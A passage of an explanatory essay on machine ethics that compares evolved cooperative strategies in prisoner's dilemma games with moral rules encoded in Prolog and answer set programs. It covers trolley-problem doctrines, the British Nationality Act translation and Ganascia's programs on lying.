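# Building machine ethics: evolving moral behaviour or encoding moral rules in logic programs

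## What are the two approaches, and where did they come from?

Machine ethics is the field that tries to enable machines to make moral decisions or respect them. Even routine tasks can require such decisions. In an example from the magazine Yale Scientific, a care robot brings an elderly patient her medicine and she refuses it. Someone has to decide beforehand either what the robot does next or how it will work that out. Some researchers also value the field because running a moral theory on a computer requires them to make it very explicit and then lets them test it.

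One way to build such a machine is rule encoding, in which people write existing moral rules by hand in a formal language that the machine can reason with. They often use a logic programming language such as Prolog, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules, and the computer answers a query by searching for a proof. The evolutionary approach starts with a population of agents that behave differently from one another. The designers score each agent's behaviour, copy the best scorers with small variations, and repeat this for many generations.

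The favourite test case for rule encoding is the trolley problem, and for the evolutionary approach it is the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opens with the driver's version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it down a branch line, where it will kill one. *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming* (Saptawijaya and Pereira) describes two other versions that matter more for programmers. In one, a bystander can throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing. In the other, a person on a footbridge can shove a heavy man onto the track to stop the trolley. Both versions weigh five lives against one, but the doctrine of double effect allows the switch and forbids the shove, because it permits a harm as a side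 effect of a greater good but not as the means to it.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The field's standard vocabulary comes from *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach that sorts the strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer starts from a stated moral theory or code and turns it into a procedure. A bottom-up designer sets a goal or standard, which need not be formulated as a theory, and lets the behaviour form through learning or selection. Hybrids use some of each. Allen, Smit and Wallach have a fairly modest aim. They want agents that act as if they were moral agents, and they expect different strategies to need different criteria of success.

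Rule encoding is a clear example of top-down design. The evolutionary approach is one of several kinds of bottom-up design. Others include training a neural network on cases that people have judged and letting an agent learn by trial and error.

According to Wallach, as Yale Scientific reports, the choice between the two approaches depends on how much the designers can foresee. While a robot has little autonomy, they can list the situations it will meet and program a response to each. Once they can no longer predict what will happen, the machine needs some capacity to judge for itself. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* instead argues that top-down design is the better choice wherever the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. These two criteria can conflict, because everyone may agree about what a robot should do in a situation that no designer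 thought of.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The game takes its name from a story about two suspects held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get medium sentences, and if neither does, both get short ones. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

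A cleaner version, the donation game, drops the prison. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* defines it with two numbers. A player who cooperates pays a cost *c*, and the other player receives a benefit *b*. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the payoffs are these (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
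|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player always scores exactly 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3. Against a defector, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields 0. If both defect for this reason, they get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, both players' preference for the altruistic outcome over the selfish one led the philosopher David Gauthier and others to think that the game reveals something important about morality.

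Cooperation can pay off better when players meet repeatedly. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament in which each pair of players met many times. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, two Tit for Tat players earn 20 each. Against a player who always defects, Tit for Tat loses 1 and the defector gains 3 in the first round, and neither gains or loses anything after that.

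### Danielson's players

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson did not think Tit for Tat had much to do with morality. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), a commentary by the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps published two years after Danielson's book, Danielson regarded the strategy as selfishness that takes future gains into account. In his view, the game could model moral behaviour only in a single round, when there is no future gain to wait for.

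So in *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) changed a different feature of the game. He wrote each player as a Prolog program that can examine its opponent's program, and so its strategy, before choosing a move. This let him test a theory of Gauthier's. As *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises it, self-interested agents who accept moral constraints ("constrained maximizers") end up better off than those who do not ("straightforward maximizers"), because over time other people exclude the second group from profitable cooperation. In the game, Gauthier's constrained maximizer becomes a conditional cooperator, which cooperates only with players that will cooperate.

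Danielson objected that a player who aims to do well has no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate no matter what. He therefore wrote a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players whose own cooperation is conditional and exploits those who cooperate unconditionally. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at the fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who sells at the fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

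A benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 make the difference easy to calculate. Each row shows what one player earns in a single round against each of the others.

| | vs unconditional cooperator | vs defector | vs conditional cooperator | vs reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
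| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The reciprocal cooperator comes first, beating the conditional cooperator only by the extra point it takes from the unconditional cooperator. The bottom right-hand figure also depends on an assumption about what happens when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation is conditional in the right way, and neither can safely go first. Philipps regards such cases as undecidable and proposes that, by default, players who follow the same rule should cooperate when that rule does not settle the matter. Danielson had already suggested something similar but narrower. Without such a default, the two earn 0 from each other, the reciprocal cooperator's total drops to 5, and the conditional cooperator wins.

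Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge and answered it with an evolutionary argument. He argued that conditional cooperators allow unconditional cooperators to survive, and that defectors survive by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. A society of reciprocal cooperators drives out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Philipps was not persuaded, and compared the reasoning to that of a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thought that once the rabbits are replaced with real people, the attempt to derive morality from rationality has plainly failed.

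Danielson claims that his moral robots did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and mutual defection is the worst result for both. The claim holds in a limited sense, because players who can constrain themselves, and can see who else does, make gains that pure maximizers miss. But the most successful moral player exploits the generous, which makes the label "moral" questionable. The problem is worse in Chicken, where, as Philipps points out, players do well by being tough with the soft and soft with the tough.

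The result also comes from a game in which players can read each other's minds, which ordinary players cannot do. In a later encyclopedia entry, Danielson wrote that in his 1992 book, *Artificial Morality*, he had expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He added that later authors expected less.

### From writing players to breeding them

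Danielson wrote his first players by hand, but rules of this sort are well suited to breeding, as Philipps showed on paper. Each rule is a string of two responses, the first to a cooperator and the second to a defector, so "always cooperate" is CC and "always defect" is DD. Cutting both strings in the middle and swapping the tails produces CD, which is Gauthier's conditional cooperator, and DC, the bully that does so well in Chicken.

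A rule at the next level up has four responses, one to each of the four simple rules: always cooperate, conditional cooperator, bully and always defect. At this level, the conditional cooperator is written CCDD and the bully DDCC. Cutting both after the first letter and swapping the ends again produces two children. One is CDCC, which Philipps expected to fail. The other is DCDD, the reciprocal cooperator, which is Danielson's controversial player and a grandchild of the two simplest rules, always cooperate and always defect.

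Philipps chose the cuts that led to rules he already knew. A real genetic algorithm would cut at random and have to test the resulting rules, and the number of candidates grows quickly, from 4 rules at the first level of reflection to 16 at the second and 65,536 at the third. He also argued that people should judge the rules by moral concepts from outside the simulation, not by survival alone, and use the simulation to check that the rules they favour are robust.

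Genetic programming takes the same idea further. Koza's *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents* describes breeding whole computer programs that vary in size and shape, whereas Philipps's strings have a fixed length. Koza also lets two populations evolve at once. Danielson adopted the method too, and by 1998, in a chapter of *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution*, which he edited, he was using it to evolve the kind of players he had once written in Prolog. His evolutionary work only partly vindicated those earlier players. In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), he concluded that reciprocity is necessary for the best level of cooperation but does not guarantee it.

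### Content and representation

Over his career, Danielson kept the game and the general type of player but changed who or what came up with the player's rule. This makes it hard to treat the two approaches as simple opposites. The usual contrast between encoded and evolved ethics combines two questions that his work separates. The first is whether the moral content comes from a person's code or from selection. The second is whether the machine holds that content as rules that people can read or as something like the connection weights of a neural network.

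Hand-written ethics is often easier to read than evolved ethics, but not always. The strings Philipps bred are only four letters long, and anyone who knows the order of the responses can see what DCDD does. He complained that Danielson's hand-written Prolog, on the other hand, runs on the computer but nobody can grasp it intuitively.

A more recent case is *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), which puts agents with different moral preferences into a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers specify the preferences, so that part is top-down. The agents then learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward, and each ends up with a set of learned values that no one wrote. The method looks a lot like rule encoding in its content, but not in how that content is represented.

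Critics may object that an evolved agent is a black box, or that nobody chose its values. The first objection is about how the agent's values are represented, so a designer might answer it by evolving programs in a readable language. Readable code would not answer the second objection, which is about what the values are.

### Two purposes and two realms

Some people who evolve cooperative agents want to know how human morality could have arisen, rather than to build a moral machine. In his encyclopedia entry, Danielson separates moral science, which aims to model people realistically, from moral engineering, which aims to produce programs that work. He compares an effective ethical program to the chess computer Deep Blue, from whose success psychologists learned little about how people play chess. Moral science therefore needs evidence from people. His example is the sociologist Peter Kollock,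 who used human subjects to test a model in which people cooperate because they perceive a social dilemma as a more benign game than it is.

Danielson classed most of the work with simple agents in simple games, including his own, as engineering that proves moral behaviour can be programmed. But he wrote that no multiagent system of the time was sophisticated enough to understand harm to humans. A simulation in which cooperators take over may help to explain why people cooperate, but an engineer who uses the result still has to ask whether a robot in a hospital ward faces a situation similar to the game.

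Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, computer scientists who have worked with both methods, separate them by subject matter. *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics* distinguishes an individual realm from a collective one. The individual realm concerns how one agent reasons about what it may do, and they use logic programming to model it. They see logic programming as a natural fit because moral rules have exceptions, and logic programs have a standard way to express exceptions. This is default negation, which treats a statement as false unless it can be proved. Their programs for the trolley problem apply the doctrine of double effect and return the permissible actions.

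Research on the collective realm studies how norms arise among many agents, using evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread according to the payoffs they earn. The agents start with a fixed set of actions and cannot deliberate. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that cooperation grows when some agents gain an ability such as recognising another's intentions, apologising, or making commitments. In the commitment model, a player can pay a small cost to propose a deal before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and a partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a partner who cooperates gets 2 and one who defects gets 3 minus the compensation, so defecting is worse if the compensation is above 1.

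The two researchers want to combine the approaches by giving the agents in a population the kind of reasoning that their logic programs supply. The agents in their earlier evolutionary models did not have this reasoning. An agent could switch to a more successful strategy, but no strategy could take on features of another, whereas Philipps's strings can. People had written every strategy, and selection determined how common each one became.

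## How does a logic program reach a moral verdict?

A fact in a Prolog program is a statement that the program treats as true. For example, `harm(bridge_man_hit).` means that it is a harm if the trolley hits the man from the footbridge. A rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The sign `:-` between them means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a word that starts with a capital letter is a variable.

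Two rules are enough for a first version of the doctrine of double effect:

```
permissible(A) :- option(A), not impermissible(A).
impermissible(A) :- causes(A,H), harm(H), means(H,G), goal(G).
```

Under the program's rules, an action is permissible if it is one of the options and there is no proof that it is impermissible. It is impermissible if it causes a harm that is the means to a goal.

Neither rule mentions trolleys, which come in with the facts. These facts cover the bystander at the switch, the person on the footbridge, and the option of doing nothing:

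```
option(divert).    causes(divert, side_man_hit).    harm(side_man_hit).
option(push).      causes(push, bridge_man_hit).    harm(bridge_man_hit).
option(wait).      causes(wait, five_hit).          harm(five_hit).

goal(five_saved).
means(bridge_man_hit, five_saved).
```

The last line encodes the moral difference between pushing and diverting. Pushing saves the five only because the trolley hits the man, so the collision is a means to saving them. Diverting would save them even if the side track were empty, so the program has no such line for the man standing there.

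### Two queries, step by step

Suppose someone types `?- permissible(divert).` Prolog then searches for a proof:

1. The query matches the conclusion of the first rule if A is `divert`. That leaves two conditions to establish.
2. The first condition, `option(divert)`, is a fact.
3. The second condition is `not impermissible(divert)`. To check it, Prolog tries to prove `impermissible(divert)` with the second rule.
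4. `causes(divert,H)` matches a fact if H is `side_man_hit`, and `harm(side_man_hit)` is a fact too.
5. `means(side_man_hit,G)` matches nothing. Prolog goes back to look for another effect of diverting and finds none.
6. The attempt to prove `impermissible(divert)` has failed, so `not impermissible(divert)` succeeds. The answer is yes.

The query `?- permissible(push).` starts in the same way but ends differently:

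1. `option(push)` is a fact, so Prolog tries to prove `impermissible(push)`.
2. `causes(push,H)` matches if H is `bridge_man_hit`, which is a harm.
3. `means(bridge_man_hit,G)` matches if G is `five_saved`.
4. `goal(five_saved)` is a fact, which completes the proof of `impermissible(push)`.
5. `not impermissible(push)` therefore fails. No other rule has `permissible` as its conclusion, so the answer is no.

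A query can also contain a variable. `?- permissible(X).` returns `divert` and then `wait`.

### Negation as failure and default rules

Step 6 of the first trace uses default negation, also called negation as failure. Prolog accepts diverting because it cannot prove that diverting is impermissible, without finding any positive reason for it. Any fact that the programmer left out therefore counts as false. The order of the conditions also matters. If `not impermissible(A)` came before `option(A)`, the query `?- permissible(X).` would return nothing, because Prolog would search for any impermissible action, find `push`, and stop.

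Negation as failure makes the first rule a default rule, so every option is permissible unless the second rule supplies an exception. Exceptions can also have exceptions. If the man on the bridge had volunteered, a programmer who thought this mattered could add the condition `not consented(H)` to the second rule and the fact `consented(bridge_man_hit)` to the program. The proof that pushing is impermissible would then fail, and pushing would become permissible. A new premise can therefore remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, give this as a reason for using logics with this property in machine ethics, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do.

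The two rules still leave out half of the doctrine, the requirement of a greater good, because the program doesn't count deaths. It would permit diverting a trolley from one person towards five, since the five deaths would be a side effect of saving the one. In the original case it permits both diverting and waiting without preferring either, so a machine that has to act needs some way to compare the options.

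### Answer set programming

Answer set programming uses rules that look much the same, but it searches for whole sets of conclusions instead of one proof. A program called a solver computes every set that the rules allow. Each of these answer sets represents a possible solution, and there may be several or none. According to Dyoub and colleagues, an answer set program without constraints or circular negations coincides with a Prolog program. The trolley program has neither, so it has a single answer set, which contains `permissible(divert)`, `permissible(wait)` and `impermissible(push)`.

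The difference appears when the program has to represent a choice. For the person on the footbridge, one could add three lines:

```
choose(push) :- not choose(wait).
choose(wait) :- not choose(push).
:- choose(A), impermissible(A).
```

In ordinary Prolog, a query about `choose(push)` would loop forever, because each of the first two lines depends on the failure of the other. From those two lines, a solver instead finds two consistent answer sets, one in which the person pushes and one in which the person waits. The third line is an integrity constraint, a rule with no conclusion whose conditions must never all be true together. It eliminates the answer set in which the person pushes, leaving only the one in which the person waits.

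### The Loop case

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five. A heavy man is on the loop, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches them. The person at the switch makes the same movement as before, and again one man dies and five live. But this time, if the man were not there, the trolley would kill the five anyway.

The new facts follow the pattern of the old ones:

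```
option(loop_divert).    causes(loop_divert, loop_man_hit).
harm(loop_man_hit).     means(loop_man_hit, five_saved).
```

Prolog now answers no to the query `?- permissible(loop_divert).`, as it did to the one about pushing, because it finds a harm that is a means to saving the five. Double effect therefore forbids diverting in the Loop case, although it allows diverting onto an ordinary side track.

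In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka's remark that diverting the trolley in the Loop case strikes most moral philosophers as permissible. Otsuka explains why by referring to the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. Kamm distinguishes between doing something *in order that* a harm will occur and doing it *because* the harm will occur. She forbids the first but can allow the second. On her account, the person diverts the trolley to stop it from hitting the five head-on. The trolley would then come back round the loop towards them, but hitting the man will stop it. So the person diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

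To turn the program into a version of triple effect, one adds a condition to the second rule:

```
impermissible(A) :- causes(A,H), harm(H), means(H,G), goal(G), aims_at(A,H).
```

The encoding of the footbridge case needs the fact `aims_at(push, bridge_man_hit)`, since the only point of the push is to put the man in the trolley's way. Pushing remains impermissible. On Kamm's view, the Loop case has no such fact, so diverting becomes permissible.

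In another variant, Loop-Push, the loop is empty when the trolley approaches. The agent diverts the trolley and also shoves a man onto the loop to stop it. The shove has no other purpose, so this case does need an `aims_at` fact, and triple effect and double effect both forbid the action.

The disagreement about the Loop case is therefore over whether the program should contain `aims_at(loop_divert, loop_man_hit)`. Someone who rejects Kamm's account can reply that diverting would achieve nothing without the man, so whoever diverts relies on the collision just as the person on the footbridge does. Both sides can write a working program, and Prolog can derive what follows from each position, but a person has to choose between them.

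### Pereira and Saptawijaya's method

Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs choose what to do, rather than only giving a yes or no about each action. They wrote the programs for six trolley cases and ran them in ACORDA, a system that combines a version of Prolog with an answer set solver.

The method relies on abduction. In the philosophy of science, abduction means inferring the best explanation of some evidence, but it has a wider use in logic programming. The programmer lists statements that the program may assume, called abducibles, and the computer looks among these for assumptions that lead to a goal without breaking any constraint. In the trolley programs, the abducibles are the possible decisions, such as throwing the switch or just watching.

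ACORDA first assumes each available decision and works out what would follow. A decision is available only if the situation gives some reason to expect it and none to rule it out, so the agent can throw the switch only if there is a side track. In the bystander case, if the agent throws the switch, the five survive and one man is killed unintentionally, whereas if the agent watches, the five die. One integrity constraint requires every scenario to reach some ending, so that there is always something to compare.

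A second constraint removes every scenario that involves intentional killing. Finally, preference rules compare the remaining scenarios and keep the one with the fewest deaths. In the bystander case, both watching and throwing the switch satisfy the constraint, and the preference rules select the switch because one death is better than five. In a case where the switch would drop a heavy man from a bridge into the trolley's path, the constraint removes the switch, leaving only watching. When the researchers gave the person on the footbridge a heavy rock as well as a heavy man to push, ACORDA selected the rock.

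In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira connect these two stages to psychology's dual-process model, which holds that quick reactions and slower deliberation both contribute to moral judgement. They compare the constraint to an immediate refusal to use someone as a means, and the preference rules to a more deliberate weighing of outcomes. The analogy is structural, since ACORDA's results provide no evidence about how people think.

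The result depends heavily on how the programmers decide which killings are intentional. In the footbridge program, a killing is intentional if the thing that stops the trolley is human. This physical test gives the expected answers in the cases they tried. In the bystander program, however, they wrote directly into the rule for the ending that the killing is unintentional. They also wrote a separate program for each case. For triple effect, they changed the definition so that a killing is intentional only if the agent has placed the man on the track. Under this definition, ACORDA throws the switch if a man is already standing on the loop, but does nothing if the loop is empty and the agent would have to shove someone onto it.

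Pereira and Saptawijaya also had to adjust the ranking for a variant of the footbridge case in which the program covers two possible situations, one with a man next to the agent and the other with a rock. The usual preference rules would have compared the five deaths from watching in the first situation with the zero deaths from shoving the rock in the second, and rejected watching. But the agent in the first situation has no rock, and watching is the only permissible option. They replaced the ranking with a special rule that removes a scenario only if five people die while a rock is within reach.

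### The counterfactual test

In later work, Pereira and Saptawijaya found a way to calculate whether a harm is a means instead of having someone enter it as a fact. Their program evaluates a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For the Loop case, the statement is "if the man had not been hit, the five would not have been saved". If this is true, the harm was a means and double effect forbids the action; otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

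They adapted the procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, leaving out the probabilities. A four-line program of cause and effect is enough to illustrate it for both versions of the loop:

```
saved :- divert, hit.
hit :- divert, on_loop.
on_loop :- already_there.
on_loop :- push.
```

The computation has three steps. In the Loop case they go like this:

1. **Abduction.** The program looks for assumptions that explain what actually happened, which is that the trolley hit the man and the five survived. It assumes `divert` and `already_there`, and keeps these fixed as the background.
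2. **Intervention.** A temporary update makes the "if" part of the statement true. It sets `hit` to false and overrides the rule that would otherwise make it true. Everything else stays the same, so the trolley is still on the loop.
3. **Evaluation.** The program works out the consequences again. `saved` requires `hit`, so the five are no longer saved. The counterfactual is true, and double effect forbids diverting.

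For an ordinary side track, the first line would be `saved :- divert.` The five are then still saved when `hit` is set to false, so the counterfactual is false and diverting is permissible.

Triple effect requires more checks. The program first checks that the man would not have been hit if he had not been on the loop. It then evaluates "if the man had not been pushed, he would not have been hit". In the Loop case this is false, because nobody pushed him and he was already there, so triple effect permits diverting. In Loop-Push, the background assumptions are `divert` and `push`. Removing `push` leaves the loop empty, so `hit` becomes false and the counterfactual is true. Triple effect forbids the action in this case because the agent had to put the man on the loop to get the benefit.

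This improves on typing in `means(loop_man_hit, five_saved)` by hand, because the programmer supplies only causes and effects and the moral category follows from them. But the outcome still depends on which event the programmer names as the harm. Suppose the programmer names the man's death instead of the collision. If the trolley had hit him and he had survived, his body would still have stopped it and the five would still have lived, so by the same test his death is a side effect. Double effect then permits diverting the trolley in the Loop case and even pushing the man off the footbridge. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A better proof procedure would not solve it, because the problem lies in how the programmer describes the act.

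### QUALM and changing rules

The counterfactual test runs in QUALM, a later system that combines abduction with updating a program while it is in use. QUALM also stores the solutions it finds and reuses them, a technique called tabling.

Saptawijaya and Pereira demonstrate the updating with a story about a robot that can rescue a princess by defeating either of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. The program gives the robot a survival score of 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. At first no moral rule is active, and the robot does not intend to save her. The robot then updates itself with a "utilitarian" rule, which tells it to fight only if its score is above 0.6, and it decides to fight the ninja. The princess objects to killing a human. Since the robot's rule excludes fighting the spider, it can find no acceptable plan. Finally, the princess imposes a "knight" rule,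 under which the robot must save her whatever the risk, so it fights the spider and does not survive.

The robot changes its decision each time without anyone rewriting the program, because each moral rule has a name that an update can turn on or off. The robot itself turns on the utilitarian rule and the princess imposes the knight rule, but both rules were in its program from the start.

The two researchers also describe a program for cases where nobody knows the agent's intention. A jury learns that a man from the footbridge died on the track and that someone was seen on the bridge at the time, but no one saw a shove. The program estimates the probability of an intentional shove from two pieces of evidence, whether the suspect was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. It sets the threshold for guilt beyond reasonable doubt at 0.95, so new evidence can overturn a verdict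 by moving the probability across that threshold.

### Do the verdicts match what people think?

Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted their programs to give the verdicts that most people give. They compare the programs' verdicts mainly with the results of *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), in which Hauser, Cushman and colleagues asked about 5,000 visitors to a website whether the actions in trolley cases were morally permissible. The study's main percentages are based on the first case each person saw.

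Four of their cases correspond to ones in the ACORDA programs, although in their version of the first case a passenger on the train diverts it. The legal scholar John Mikhail, a co-author of the website study, summarised people's judgements on all six cases, and Pereira and Saptawijaya also used his summary. The table compares both with the verdicts that follow from the two doctrines.

| Case | Double effect | Triple effect | Mikhail's summary | Judged permissible in Hauser and colleagues |
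|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert to a side track | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | 89% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | 11% |
| Loop: the man's body stops the trolley | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | 56% |
| Man in front of a heavy object that stops the trolley | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | 72% |
| Switch drops a man into the trolley's path | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | – |
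| Switch collapses a bridge, which stops the trolley and kills a man on it | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | – |

Double effect matches Mikhail's summary in all six cases and the website majority in three out of four. Triple effect matches Mikhail's summary in five out of six and the website majority in all four. Both mismatches are in the Loop case. In the ACORDA paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya list it as one that people judge impermissible, and report that their results fit. In their later chapter, they say that permitting it under triple effect is consistent with the website study. Each statement is true of the data it refers to, but the two doctrines give opposite answers in the Loop case, so they cannot both match what most people think about it.

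Hauser and his colleagues nevertheless took their results as evidence that people use double effect. They compared the third and fourth cases, which they designed to be alike except that the man is a means in one and a side effect in the other. 56% of people permitted the case where he is a means, and 72% permitted the case where he is a side effect. This is evidence that the distinction influences some people's judgements. ACORDA's verdicts cannot show this influence because they are all or nothing. Both figures are above half, so the 16-point gap disappears when each is reduced to a single verdict.

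The gap between diverting and pushing is far larger, at 78 points, but those cases differ in several ways. The person on the footbridge touches the victim and creates a new threat, while the passenger only redirects an existing one. A program with a single rule against killing people by physical contact would match all four website majorities, just as triple effect does. It would fail on Mikhail's fifth case, in which the agent kills the man with a switch and people still object. Matching a handful of verdicts is therefore weak evidence for a rule unless rival rules would give different verdicts on the same cases.

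The comparison was also somewhat circular. Pereira and Saptawijaya chose double effect partly because earlier research had found that it fits people's judgements, so we would expect a correct program for it to fit them too. The match shows that they encoded the doctrine properly for these cases. A test of the doctrine itself would use new cases and fix the program's verdicts before people gave theirs. The comparison also does not test the preference stage. ACORDA selects using the switch over watching in the bystander case, but the survey asked only whether using the switch is permissible. Someone can think it is permissible without believing that the passenger ought to do it.

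The match also doesn't show that people reason as the program does. Hauser and his colleagues asked people who permitted diverting but not pushing to explain the difference. Of the 330 left after excluding blank answers and answers that added assumptions to the story, only 30% gave a sufficient justification, even though any real difference between the cases counted if the person claimed that it mattered. For the two cases designed to isolate double effect, 3 of 23 people gave one. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found that people generally cited physical contact and the difference between acting and not acting, but not the difference between means and side effects. If double effect guides people's judgements, most of them are unaware of it, whereas the program needs it written as an explicit rule.

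The website study also has a limited sample. Its visitors came from 120 countries, but they were volunteers who read English, and 2,218 of the 2,646 people in the comparison of diverting and pushing were from the United States.

A deeper objection is that double effect may give the right answers for the wrong reason. Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Exploiting Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument that intention only seems to determine whether these actions are permissible. He thinks people confuse whether an action is permissible with whether the agent decided on it in the right way. In his view, permissibility usually depends on whether something justifies an exception to a general principle, such as the one against killing, whatever the agent intended. He allows that intention sometimes matters, for instance when an action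 is part of a larger plan that is itself impermissible. A programmer who agreed with Scanlon could still use default rules and negation as failure, but would have to replace the line about means with a list of the considerations that justify killing someone.

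## Which moral codes have been encoded, and how were they tested?

The trolley programs encode one doctrine at a time and apply it to a few invented cases. A real code may have hundreds of provisions that refer to one another and use undefined terms. The best-known precedent for putting such a code into Prolog is a translation of the British Nationality Act 1981. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student working with the Logic Programming Group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logical rules without expert legal help. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) calls the group's projects the first and most well known of their kind.

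### The British Nationality Act

Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the UK after the Act came into force is a British citizen if at least one parent was a citizen or settled in the UK at the time of the birth. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turn this into rules that look roughly like these:

```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X,D), in_force(D),
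              parent(P,X), qualifies(P,D).
qualifies(P,D) :- citizen_on(P,D).
qualifies(P,D) :- settled_on(P,D).
```

The "or" in the Act becomes two rules with the same conclusion. A program called APES prompts the user for each fact when the proof requires it. In the published example, the user wants to know whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. APES prompts the user to say when Peter was born, whether he was born in the UK and who his father is. The user can reply "why" to see which rule requires the answer, and type "how" at the end to see the proof.

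The researchers didn't try to define the Act's vague conditions, such as being of good character. They suggest that the simplest treatment is to assume such a condition holds and state the assumption in the answer, for example "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character."

Negation caused more trouble. Under section 1(2), a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, Prolog cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so under negation as failure it concludes that the baby has none. The program then treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of the intended result.

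Sergot and his colleagues avoided this by requiring positive evidence. Their revised rule drops the presumption in the baby's favour only if both parents have been identified and neither qualifies. They left the user to say whether a known parent fails to qualify, because deriving that from the Act would have taken too many extra rules. Answer set programming now offers a neater solution because it has a second, classical negation, which holds only when the program can prove a statement false.

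Work on this section also exposed a gap in the law. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is British. The Act makes no provision for this, and the drafters don't seem to have foreseen it.

Other sections forced Sergot and colleagues to rewrite rules they thought they had finished. They had treated "parent of" as a fixed relation, but under section 47 an illegitimate child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Since the Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, parenthood had to depend on the date, and every rule that mentioned a parent had to change. Once there were hundreds of rules, they found that the difficulty of a change depended largely on luck. The Act also contains counterfactuals, such as the condition that someone would have become a citizen if he had not died. They handled these by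 writing separate rules for the living and the dead, which they called extremely tedious.

The complete translation has about 500 rules. The team ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory and tested them on a limited number of real and hypothetical people. They did not intend to build a fully functional system. Their experiment is good evidence that a long statute can be turned into a working program, but they reported no rate of agreement with immigration officials or courts.

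Parliament had already written these rules down, whereas the builder of an ordinary expert system has to get its rules from an expert. Few moral rules have an official text, so a programmer of ethics usually has to settle what the rule is before encoding it.

### Three programs about lying

Philosophers have disputed since the 18th century whether you must always tell the truth. Immanuel Kant held that you must, even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. Benjamin Constant replied that people owe the truth only to those who deserve it. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007), the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote answer set programs for both positions and for a third that he calls Aristotelian, and ran them on a solver called smodels.

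The Aristotelian program compares actions by their worst consequences and selects the least unjust. Ganascia first encoded only that lying and murder are both bad. In half of the resulting answer sets the speaker lies, and in the other half he tells the truth and the friend dies. The program gave a definite answer only after Ganascia added a line stating that a lie is better than a murder, which eliminated all the truthful answer sets.

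Kant's position needs no such ranking. It rests on the categorical imperative, which allows people to act only on principles ("maxims") that everyone could adopt. A simplified version of Ganascia's program, in which `i` is the speaker, goes like this:

```
maxim(P,lie) :- person(P), maxim(i,lie).
untrusted(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
trusted(P) :- person(P), not untrusted(P).
ideal_world :- trusted(P).
:- not ideal_world.
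```

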